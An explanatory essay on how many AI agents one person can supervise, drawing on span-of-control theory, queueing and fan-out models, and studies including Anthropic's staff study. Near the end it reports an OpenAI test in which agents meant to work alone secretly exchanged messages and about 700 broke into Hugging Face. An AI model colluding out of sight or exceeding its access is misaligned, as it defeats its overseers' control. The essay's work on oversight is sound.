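# Span of control and formalization when one human oversees many AI agents

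## Span of control, formalization and management by exception

One person can now run dozens of AI agents at once. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things like run code or send messages. An agent asked to fix a bug opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question.

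A supervisor is the human responsible for a group of agents. Supervising an agent means giving it a task and the access it needs, telling it what to leave alone, answering its questions when it gets stuck, and accepting or rejecting the result. Some people delegate part of this work to an AI supervisor, a model that oversees other agents, but a human is still responsible for the whole group.

Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, described the work at Cindori, a maker of Mac apps where he is the only human. At first he ran several agents in parallel and was the only link between them, copying bug reports from the customer support agent's thread into a coding agent's. He then put one agent in charge of each area of the business to start other agents, follow up on their work and bring him anything that needed a decision. In two weeks in autumn 2026, the agents made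 5,001 commits (saved changes to the code). One app, Sensei, took in 662 pull requests (bundles of changes ready to merge) in five days. A person working eight-hour days would have had less than four minutes to read each one, and Sensei was one of several projects.

Gölles (2026), in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, supervises a smaller group more closely. His nine agents prepare meetings, draft price quotes and write content, and he reviews everything they produce before it goes out. This is possible with nine agents that write drafts, but it would not be at Groth's volume.

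Direct supervision, in which a person watches the work and gives instructions case by case, runs short when one human oversees many AI agents. It depends on judgment, which means deciding a case on its particulars when no rule settles it. Organizational researchers have studied the same shortage among people for about a century, and some of their findings seem to carry over to agents. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies that research to organizing agents for difficult mathematics. On 23 problems, independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and agents in a phased organization solved 78%, all with the same underlying model. These figures measure how well the agents perform, not how many of them a human can oversee.

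### Span of control

Span of control is the number of subordinates, people or agents, that one supervisor oversees directly. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The megamanager era* that the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly double the number in 2013. One engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) gave the opinion, not based on any measurement, that a human can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents.

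Older advice on managing people was stricter. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average human brain can handle "from three to six other brains". He reasoned from the working day that a chief with two experienced deputies would not have enough to do, while six would give most chiefs ten hours' work. Hamilton added that a group could be larger if each member carried less responsibility, so groups of three suited the top of an organization and groups of six the bottom. As a warning, he described a politician who took over munitions, let seventeen subordinates report to him, and nearly died of overwork.

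V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to give this advice a theoretical basis in a 1933 paper, which Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. He argued that managers count the people they supervise but forget the relationships among those people. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, which makes two more because people behave differently in company. He must also consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, since the two must work together when he is away, and this brings the total to six.

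For n subordinates there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships between one subordinate and another. There are also n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, because each subordinate can meet the supervisor in the company of any combination of the others. The total is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
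| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A fifth subordinate thus more than doubles the count. Graicunas concluded that, outside routine work, nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably only four. He based this limit on an assumption separate from the formula, that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates. He also cited the finding that most people can hold about six digits in mind, but Nelson (1966) remarked in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations* that supervising people and recognizing objects are "obviously different kinds of tasks". Graicunas's argument still holds in one respect, which is that the possible load grows much faster than the number of subordinates, so long as those subordinates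 have to deal with one another.

Graicunas recognized that condition himself. A general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led uniform brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer, had helped with the 1933 paper, according to Nickols (2011) in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*. In 1956 Urwick included the condition in his own rule, which Nelson quotes and which allows a superior at most five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks".

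For agents, the word "interlocks" matters more than the number. Twenty agents that each summarize a different document give the supervisor twenty relationships, one per agent. The agents don't affect each other, so the cross and group terms drop out. Those terms return when agents share something. Two agents that edit the same file can undo each other's work. Two that draw on one budget can each make a sensible purchase and overspend together, and two that write to the same customer can promise different prices. The supervisor then has to check combinations as well as single pieces of work. Even without the group term, twenty agents that all interact create 400 relationships.

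Agents slow each other down under the same conditions. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a code editor company, with hundreds of agents on one project. In the first design, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that no two could take the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. The company then split the roles, so that planning agents created the tasks and worker agents completed them without coordinating with each other. Hundreds of workers could then add to the same code with few conflicts. Lin measured the agents' output and not the burden on any human, but Graicunas's count would suggest the same remedy of cutting the cross relationships before cutting the number of subordinates.

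Narrow spans also have disadvantages. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, observed that the accepted principles of management, like proverbs, come in contradictory pairs. One principle held that each superior should have few subordinates, while an equally plausible one held that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before somebody acts on it. Simon set out two proposals for a small health department. The first would appoint a head nurse and a chief inspector to relieve an overloaded health officer, to whom all eleven employees reported. The second would abolish those two posts because they caused delay and repeated review. Each proposal sounds reasonable alone. Simon argued that narrow spans create red tape in a large organization, because any contact between two members must go up to a common superior and back down, but that wide spans weaken control. Advocates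 of narrow spans had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates, and he complained that they never explained how they chose the number.

In Nelson's example, overseeing 81 workers takes one executive with a span of 81, ten with a span of 9, or forty with a span of 3. Likewise, a person who can directly oversee at most nine agents would need nine AI supervisors between themselves and 81 agents.

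### Formalization

A supervisor who cannot watch everyone and does not want to add layers of management can put instructions in writing and keep records. Formalization is the degree to which written rules, procedures and records govern the work.

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as based on written documents, the "files", which staff preserve in their original or draft form. According to the extracts in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, officials follow general rules that are "more or less stable". Higher offices supervise lower ones, and there is a regulated way to appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Gölles's agents fit much of this description. Each is a folder containing a file with its role and rules, a settings file for its permissions, a board that it keeps up to date and an inbox for new work. Git, a program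 that records changes to files, keeps the history of all these folders.

Weber described bureaucracy as a type, and the Aston group, researchers in Birmingham, England, wanted to measure how closely actual organizations resembled it. In *Dimensions of organization structure*, Pugh, Hickson and colleagues (1968) built scales to profile organizations and compare them. The group defined formalization as the extent to which rules, procedures, instructions and communications are in writing, so anyone can gauge it roughly by asking which parts of the work are documented. From the scores, they identified four separate dimensions of structure, including the structuring of activities and the concentration of authority, and concluded that a single "bureaucratic type" was no longer a useful idea.

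Hinings repeated the work on nine manufacturing organizations. Formalization was again associated with specialization and standardization, and all three were related to size. Centralization belonged to a different group of measures, which were related to an organization's dependence on other organizations. So an organization can document a great deal and still leave many decisions to people low in the hierarchy. A supervisor of agents can likewise write rules that dictate each step or rules that only limit what an agent can decide by itself.

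Rules apply before and during the work, while other controls, such as output control and audits, apply to what it produces. Under output control, a supervisor judges work only by measured results, for example by accepting any code that passes a set of tests. An audit is a check of a chosen sample of the finished work. The right control for a task depends largely on how well anyone can specify the steps or measure the result.

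### Management by exception

Rules and measurements also let a supervisor leave most of the work alone. Under management by exception, routine work proceeds and only unusual cases go to the supervisor. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out the idea in *Shop Management*, first published as a paper in 1903 and later as a book. Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business who sits at a desk covered in letters and reports, puts his initial or stamp on each one, and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the whole business.

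Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager receives only condensed, comparative reports that cover every element of the work. An assistant first reviews these reports and marks departures from past averages or from the standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager can then see how things stand in a few minutes, which leaves time for broad policy and for studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

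Management by exception saves the manager's attention only because other people have already set a standard, made sure the reports are complete, and given the assistant a way to tell exceptions from ordinary cases. The manager won't see mistakes in any of this work. Exceptions also include especially good results, which is easy to overlook but worth keeping for agents, since an agent that finishes a long task in a minute may have skipped most of it.

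With AI agents, escalation means that an agent or an automatic check passes a case to the supervisor. Too little escalation hides problems, while too much overloads the supervisor again and leads to approval fatigue, in which a person who has seen many routine requests starts approving them out of habit, without examining them.

The number of agents one person can oversee depends partly on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Researchers use neglect time and the attention each agent needs to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work. When there are too many agents to supervise directly, the supervisor has to rely on written rules, output control, escalation and audits in place of some of their own judgment. The question is how much more the supervisor must rely on these controls as the span widens, and what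 they gain or lose by doing so.

One reply is that agents will soon do the managing themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now thinks he was wrong to expect that people would need to design organizations of agents carefully, much as they build companies, because AI can learn to organize work too. That may well be true of dividing up tasks, but it doesn't explain how the human who is accountable for the result would find out whether it is any good.

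### How agents differ from employees

Theories about human staff need some adjustment for agents, most obviously because anyone can copy an agent. Doubling a human team takes months of recruiting and training, which gives the organization time to adapt, but a supervisor can double a group of agents in a moment with no change in how anyone checks the work. Another difference, which Lattimer and colleagues note, is that people can roll an agent back to an earlier state, replay its work, or fork it to try an alternative.

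Agents also work much faster than people, so an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks its work.

Software can log an agent's steps, including the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Weber's officials needed scribes to keep their files, but a supervisor of agents gets these records with almost no effort, and gets far more of them than anyone can read. Agents often fail to carry what they learn from one task to the next, even with a memory system, as Lattimer and colleagues point out. An employee may remember last month's correction, but somebody usually has to write it down as a rule for an agent, which pushes the supervisor towards formalization whatever the span of control.

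The last difference is that many agents run on one model and so share its errors. Even models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three of them on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. In tests with the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of a single model failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

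*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If the errors of m agents have a correlation of ρ, the agents carry as much information as m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent judges. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.3, and so do a hundred. The 0.77 comes from forecasting, so it may be too high or too low for other work. Still, a supervisor who has nine copies of an agent check a tenth gets much less assurance than nine independent checks would give, and a badly worded rule that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. However, one correction to a shared rules file also reaches every agent that reads it.

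## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor can estimate how many agents they can handle from the attention each agent needs, how long agents wait for a reply, or how much of the agents' work the supervisor has time to read. In the examples below, these estimates are six, about four, and three agents, respectively.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before anyone ran AI agents. At the time, it took several people to operate a single unmanned vehicle, and the researchers wanted one person to operate several vehicles.

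Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), imagined a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user points it in a direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. More generally, a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Its neglect time ends when its performance falls below the lowest level the user will accept, and interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again. For identical robots that work independently,

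fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes before it finishes or gets stuck, and the supervisor then needs 4 minutes to read what it did and give it new instructions. In those 20 minutes, called the neglect time, the supervisor can attend to five other agents, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is six. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect time in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to judge how many more robots an operator could run in their free time.

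Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. A supervisor may read for five minutes and then type for ten seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long robots stayed active and how many one person could run, then calculated the interaction effort from those two figures. A supervisor of agents could do the same. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and one person can keep five of them in use, each agent must take about 5 minutes of attention.

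Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure fan-out directly. Researchers can keep adding robots until another one no longer improves the result, which is realistic but takes many trials. They can also give a person more robots than anyone could use and count, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. The second method suits agents, since software already logs when each one is running. But an agent may be running without making progress, like a robot that drives quickly towards its target and into a dead end.

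A longer neglect time does not always let one person run more agents. Olsen and Goodrich described a robot that could work alone for a long time if its user wrote the instructions in formal logic, but writing them took so much effort that the user had less free time. A supervisor who spends 15 minutes on a detailed brief so that an agent can work for an hour has a fan-out of five, one fewer than with the 20-minute agent. Repairing an agent's setup also counts as time spent on the agent, even if it then runs unattended for days.

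Neglect time also depends on the person. Someone who doesn't trust a robot intervenes sooner, which lowers the measured neglect time even though the robot is no worse. A slower robot can have a longer neglect time simply because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, switching to a slower model would raise the fan-out while each agent got less done.

The task also limits how many agents are useful. If the field has only two targets, a third robot adds nothing, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way. Many developers find the same with coding agents. One developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that reconciling overlapping work by several agents took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

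Even with well-separated tasks, the supervisor in the example could handle at most six agents, because the formula doesn't account for waiting. The supervisor could reach six only if each agent needed help just as the supervisor became free.

### Waiting for the supervisor

In practice, requests bunch together. Two agents may finish within a minute of each other, then nothing happens for ten minutes, then three get stuck at once. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the resulting delay. The relevant model comes from an old engineering problem in which one mechanic looks after several machines.

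Suppose N agents share one supervisor, who deals with one request at a time. Each agent works for 20 minutes on average and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Both times vary at random following an exponential distribution, which means many short times and a few long ones. Let a be interaction time divided by neglect time, here 0.2. The chance that the supervisor has nothing to do at a given moment is

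p₀ = 1 / [sum over n from 0 to N of (N! / (N − n)!) × aⁿ].

The supervisor is busy for a share 1 − p₀ of the time and completes (1 − p₀)/4 requests a minute. Each agent therefore gets a turn every 4N/(1 − p₀) minutes on average. Subtracting the 20 minutes of work and the 4 minutes of attention gives the agent's average wait in line.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait (minutes) | Agents working at any moment |
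|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 24.2 | 5.0 |

With six agents, each request waits about 6 minutes before the supervisor gets to it. With twelve, it waits about 24 minutes, which is longer than the 20 minutes an agent works between requests, and the six extra agents raise the average number working at once by only one. That average cannot exceed five, because the supervisor can answer at most 15 requests an hour and each answer keeps one agent working for 20 minutes, which makes 300 minutes of agent work per hour.

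Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula for drones:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The wait depends on the number of agents, so the fan-out from the formula has to match the number of agents used to calculate the wait. With six agents, each waits 5.7 minutes and the fan-out is about three, so six is too many. With four agents, each waits 2.6 minutes and the fan-out is 4.03. The estimate for the example therefore drops from six agents to four.

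Besides the time a drone waits in line for help, Cummings and Mitchell counted the time lost when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They called this a loss of situation awareness, and it can happen when an operator is overloaded or bored. The queue model leaves out this delay because it assumes that the supervisor sees every request immediately.

To measure these delays, they built a simulation in which one person supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences before a deadline. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and in some versions also armed and fired the weapons. According to lecture slides from MIT, there were 12 participants, nine of them pilots, in four groups of three. Each group worked with a different level of automation, from manual to "super active", under both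 low and high workload.

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The prediction fell by 36% even under management by exception, where there should have been little waiting. Each group had only three operators, so the percentages are imprecise. The simulation always had four drones, so the study predicted capacity from measured delays and did not observe operators failing as the number of drones rose.

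In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. Several studies, including this one, found that operators do significantly worse when they are busy for more than about 70% of the time. In the table above, the supervisor is busy 60% of the time with four agents and 72% with five, so this threshold also suggests a limit of four.

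The threshold comes from military simulations, and nobody has established it for people who supervise AI agents. Supervisors can still apply it without knowing anything about queues, by estimating how much of the day they spend answering agents. If that is nearly all of it, the span is too wide, even if every request eventually gets a reply.

The harm from waiting depends on the work. A drone that waits too long may miss its target or crash. When a coding agent stops to ask a question, waiting mostly delays the task, and a 24-minute wait may be fine if nobody needs the result until the next day. An agent that has gone wrong without stopping is more worrying, because it isn't in the queue and continues to act while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

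### Better tools for tracking agents

Software can shorten some of these delays. Long and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Columbia University, first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. The developers arranged their windows so they could see every agent and watched for a spinner to stop, but they still found agents that had been waiting for an answer to a question. One developer returned to a window and could not remember what they had told the agent to do.

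The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which works alongside existing coding tools. It suggests which tasks can run at the same time and which would change the same file. It also keeps short summaries of what each agent has done, and shows a dashboard where an agent's card blinks when the agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot. Each spent 20 minutes on one small app with it and 20 minutes on another without it, and the researchers varied the order. Each app came with six tickets, or small programming jobs, including two that changed the same file and two where one job depended on the other.

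| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their peak. They also reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed them. Failing to notice this was the problem that had hurt the drone operators most. The small differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, nor was the difference in how much the developers trusted the output.

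Neither condition required developers to review or merge the code, which is an important part of supervision. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change somebody had actually made. ParallelPilot helped people keep up with agents in short sessions, but the gain of one agent might be smaller if they also had to check that the code was correct. Most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, so a tool that organizes the work may have helped them more than it would help an expert.

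One of the two developers who did not prefer ParallelPilot worried about "giving up control" and reported thinking less hard about the details. A supervisor who reads only summaries saves time but has to trust them.

### The reading budget

The last estimate starts from the output. Take an invented office with one supervisor and 40 agents, each of which closes 30 cases a day, such as refund requests. That makes 1,200 cases. A full review, in which the supervisor reads the case and decides whether the agent handled it correctly, takes 4 minutes, and the supervisor has 6 hours a day for reviews. The share of cases they can review is

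review time / (agents × cases per agent × time per review) = 360 / (40 × 30 × 4) = 7.5%.

That is 90 cases out of 1,200. A supervisor who wanted to review every case could oversee only three agents. Reviewing all 40 agents' work would take 80 hours a day, or more than 13 supervisors. One supervisor reviewing all 1,200 cases would have 18 seconds for each.

The 40 agents might still ask for very little attention. If each needed help once a day for 4 minutes, helping them all would take 160 minutes. A supervisor could manage that easily and feel in control of the office. But if that time came out of the same 6 hours, 200 minutes would remain for reviews, enough for 50 cases, or about 4%. Later examples with this office omit these requests and use the full 90 reviews.

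Agents that write code or long reports make the problem worse, because one agent can produce text faster than a person can read it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and an adult reads around 5 tokens a second. They also cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 meaningful lines of code a minute, while a person reading with concentration gets through 20 to 40.

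### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The best figures on this problem in a real organization come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages, interviewers' forms on job applicants, and interviews with 17 employees.

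By August 2026, the agents that employees ran directly were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Agent hours include the time that agents and their subagents (agents started by another agent) spend generating text or using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are based on an assumed 40-hour week for everyone.

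Six to one is therefore a ratio of working hours, not a span of control of six. An employee might deal with one agent that has started five subagents, or might follow six separate conversations. These make very different demands on attention, although both count as six agents.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gets its title from an employee's description of the job. In the queue example, a supervisor would need 25 agents before their waiting time reached 80%, including the time the supervisor spends dealing with each agent. But a single agent also waits 80% of the time if it works for one minute and its user takes four minutes to reply. The 80% figure shows that people respond much more slowly than agents work, but not whether each person has too many agents.

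Leaving agents idle may not matter much, since an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A supervisor who rushes reviews to keep every agent running sacrifices their own attention, the scarcer resource, to save agent time.

Agents also make poor use of that attention. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. According to Hochstein, an agent can't judge when to interrupt because it knows too little about what its user is doing or cares about at the time. In the queue model, every request waits its turn, so urgent requests wait as long as the others if they all look alike.

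The study also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produced in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives these figures from it:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
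| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At those speeds, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. An engineer could not read it all in a week, which has only 168 hours, and would get through about 9% in 40 hours.

These hours could overstate or understate the time review takes. Much of what an agent writes is of no use once the task is done, so a supervisor can skip it. But code takes longer to read than ordinary prose, and deciding whether something is correct takes longer than reading it. The differences between departments are probably more reliable than the hours themselves. A marketing employee could read everything and have most of the week left, while an engineer has to choose what to read.

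Employees responded by spending more effort on managing agents. This "meta-work", as the study calls it, rose from 10% to 22% of sessions. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, an automatic classifier estimated these shares from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. It counted activities such as writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing work for other agents, building a monitoring dashboard and documenting how to do a task. Infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%.

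The employees had far too much output to read, so they spent part of their time on written instructions and records that would let them read less of it. This is a move towards formalization. Some went further and had one agent review another's output or sort the requests from other agents.

The study also compared the code each person's agents wrote with the code that person wrote by hand in the same month and folder. It found no difference in how often anyone later deleted or reverted the code. This counts against the idea that work must be worse if nobody can read all of it. However, people only revert code when they notice something wrong with it, so this comparison would miss errors that nobody has found.

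All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes and sells the agents it studied. Its staff have unusually good access to them and, in one employee's words, feel "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The company also tripled in size within a year, and employees chose when to start using agents, so it is hard to separate the agents' effects from those of other changes. Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the calculations. The figures are a guide to what can happen in a company that uses agents very heavily, but an ordinary office would need to measure its own.

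### Why longer tasks don't make more of the work readable

Agents can work on longer and longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

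Agents that can handle longer tasks usually need less frequent attention. If neglect time rises from 20 minutes to 200 and each interaction still takes 4 minutes, the fan-out rises from 6 to 51. The supervisor's reading speed stays the same, and the formula for the reading budget does not include neglect time. If each agent produces as much per hour as before, 51 agents produce eight and a half times as much as six, and the share that the supervisor can read falls by the same factor.

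A time horizon also differs from a neglect time. An agent may need only an hour for a task that would take a person 27 hours, so the supervisor gets back a large amount of finished work after a short absence. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a supervisor who assigns tasks of that length should expect about half of them to fail. Shorter tasks fail less often, but someone still has to look for the failures because the agent won't necessarily report them.

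Better models can ease the problem in other ways. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the supervisor to miss. A model that writes a clear explanation, or writes a test that anyone can run, may shorten reviews. In the invented office, cutting the review time from 4 minutes to 2 would double the share of cases reviewed to 15%. To review all 1,200 cases, the supervisor would need to check each one reliably in 18 seconds.

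### A fixed limit or one that depends on the task

Some people would prefer a fixed limit. Davenport sets his at about ten agents, arguing that neither a person nor a group could keep track of what a larger number were doing, and he wants to outlaw large swarms. He mentions an OpenAI test of 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. They found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

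That incident is a serious problem for the estimates above, which all assume that agents work independently. If agents start to communicate without the supervisor's knowledge, the cross relationships that Graicunas counted matter again, and a count of individual agents or cases understates the work of supervising them. But the incident involved more than a thousand agents, so it can't show whether the limit should be ten, five or thirty. It is stronger evidence for separating agents and watching the channels between them.

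Microsoft expects companies to look for their own "human-agent ratio", which will vary by task, process and industry. Its example is a data scientist who uses three agents, one to collect new research, one to help with statistics and one to draft briefs. Microsoft warns that a bad ratio could overwhelm employees, but it doesn't explain how to calculate a good one.

The evidence suggests that the number of agents one person can supervise depends on the task. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator could control from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending partly on how much the aircraft could do alone. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed typically ran three agents at a time, but one handed small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. Ten agents would be far too many for someone who had to review 30 cases from each of them every day, but a person checking reports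 that take seconds to read could supervise more.

Davenport's figure is still a sensible warning for direct supervision. For a fan-out of ten, each agent has to work alone nine times as long as an interaction takes, and longer if there is waiting. Someone who claims to supervise 20 agents closely should be able to explain how the interaction times and the time agents work alone make that possible.

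A person judging that claim can ask how long agents run before they need help in an ordinary week, how long each interaction takes, how long requests wait, and how many finished pieces of work the supervisor examined. Some of these figures may look good while others look bad. The supervisor of the invented office could answer every request within minutes and still leave 1,110 of the day's 1,200 cases unread. Whether that supervision is adequate depends on what else would catch a mistake in the unread cases.

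## Choosing between direct supervision, rules, output checks and training

The supervisor in the invented office leaves 1,110 cases unread each day, so something other than reading has to prevent or catch mistakes in them. Companies face the same problem when they grow too large for one boss to watch everyone work, and their substitutes for direct supervision have close counterparts for agents.

### Substitutes for watching the work

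The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), introduced these substitutes with an imaginary potter, Ms. Raku. She starts alone, then hires an assistant, and the two coordinate by talking. Once seven people share the studio, 21 pairs might need to talk. Someone trips over a pail of glaze, and a batch of planters comes out fuchsia by mistake, so Ms. Raku appoints a manager to direct the others. Later she splits the work into assembly lines with standard instructions. When the firm has grown into several divisions, she reviews their profit and growth each quarter and steps in only if the figures fall short. Some of her early assistants needed little direction because she had hired them straight from pottery school.

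Mintzberg calls coordination through informal talk "mutual adjustment". His other four coordination mechanisms are direct supervision and the standardization of work processes, outputs and skills. A supervisor of agents can use all four.

| Mechanism | Mintzberg's example | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | A quarterback calls each play | Live steering: the supervisor watches an agent and redirects it |
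| Standard work processes | A purchasing agent must get three bids on any order over $10,000 | Permissions and procedures |
| Standard outputs | A taxi driver learns the destination but chooses the route | Tests and acceptance criteria (conditions a result must meet before anyone uses it) |
| Standard skills | A surgeon and an anaesthetist know from their training what to expect of each other | The model's own training and guiding principles |

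Directly supervising an agent while it works takes the supervisor's time, and each extra agent takes more. A procedure or test takes time to write, but then a hundred agents can use it with little more of the supervisor's time than one agent would need. Training takes the least of the supervisor's time because the company that made the model has already done it.

Mintzberg thought that organizations change how they coordinate work as it gets more complicated. They standardize the process for simple, routine tasks. If the work is too complex for that, they specify the result and let the worker choose the method. If nobody can specify the result either, they hire people with the right training. For the hardest problems they go back to mutual adjustment. The specialists who put the first astronauts on the moon had to adapt to one another because nobody knew at first exactly what the job would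 require.

Most organizations mix all the mechanisms, and Mintzberg argued that every organization needs some direct supervision to override the rules when something breaks. His example was the electric grid joining Canada and the northeastern United States, which ran automatically without an effective override and failed in the blackout of 1965. A supervisor of AI agents likewise needs a way to stop all of them, even if the supervisor doesn't direct any of them in an ordinary week.

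### Two questions about a task

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) based the choice of control on whether we know how the work should be done and whether we can measure the result.

He had been studying a parts distributor where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Storing and shipping those items took about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers. The buyers asked several manufacturers to quote for each item, so their supervisor could judge a purchase largely by its price. The warehouse had no such simple measure, so its foremen had to watch people pick and pack. Moving boxes takes more people than requesting quotes, so control can't explain the whole difference in staff, but the buyers' supervisor could check their work much more easily.

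Ouchi illustrated the four possible answers with a tin-can plant, a fashion boutique, the Apollo moon programme and a research laboratory. The table applies his questions to four tasks for agents.

| | Measurable result | Result hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Known steps** | Copy customer records into a new database: control the steps or check the result | Screen suppliers against a sanctions list: control the steps |
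| **Unknown steps** | Make a slow program run faster: check the result | Propose research for a company's laboratory: rely on training and read the work |

When an agent copies records from one database to another, its supervisor can prescribe the steps or compare the two databases afterwards. Apollo's engineers had the same choice, because they could specify every step and would also know whether the capsule came back. Ouchi would normally pick the less expensive control, but a failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step. For agents, the choice depends on whether the supervisor can undo a mistake. A supervisor can easily delete a bad copy of a database and start again, but checking the result is too late if an agent has already sent 10,000 payments.

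A supervisor can judge the sanctions task by how the agent does it, as in the tin-can plant, where anyone who sees the machines run correctly knows the cans are good. A report of "no match" looks the same whether the agent searched for every spelling of a supplier's name or for none of them. The supervisor therefore needs a fixed procedure and a log of the searches.

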